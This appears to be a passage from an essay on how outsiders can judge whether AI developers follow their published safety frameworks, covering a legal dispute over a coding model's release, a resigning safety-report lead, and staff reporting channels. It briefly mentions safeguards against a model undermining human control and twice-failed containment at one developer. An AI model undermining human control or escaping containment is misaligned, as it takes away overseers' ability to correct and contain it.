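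California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model undermining human control. OpenAI denied any violation and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

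OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended. But if a developer can defend itself by saying that its own rule is unclear, outsiders can't use the rule to predict what it will do, and the developer could have written it more clearly. Whether or not the release was lawful, the dispute is evidence that this part of the framework was too imprecise to work as a commitment.

### What staff say

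Employees who write a developer's safety documents are especially well placed to judge its published account, because they know what was in the drafts.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI said in response that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

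Both could be right. OpenAI had just paused its most important training for 11 days, which supports its answer. But it needed to pause because containment had failed for the second time in a few months, which one might expect from a company with a poor safety culture. "Broken" is too general for an outsider to check. Robinson's testimony would be far stronger evidence if he described something specific, such as a test result that managers removed from a system card, because OpenAI would then have to produce the draft or explain its absence.

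People who resign aren't neutral, since they may be disappointed about a lost argument or a missed promotion. They also know less about what happened after they left. Their statements deserve more weight if they gave up money to speak, if colleagues who left separately describe the same events, or if documents later confirm them.

A lack of public complaints from staff is weak evidence that a developer practises its stated risk management, because staff may be under pressure not to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

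Internal complaints are harder to see but may reveal more, since most employees who notice a problem don't resign over it. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given staff more ways to report breaches of its scaling policy, including a way to ask informally whether something counts as one. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether anyone uses them. Anthropic could publish how many reports it received, how many it upheld and what it changed as a result. Zero reports would be a bad sign at a company of its size in a year with this many failures.
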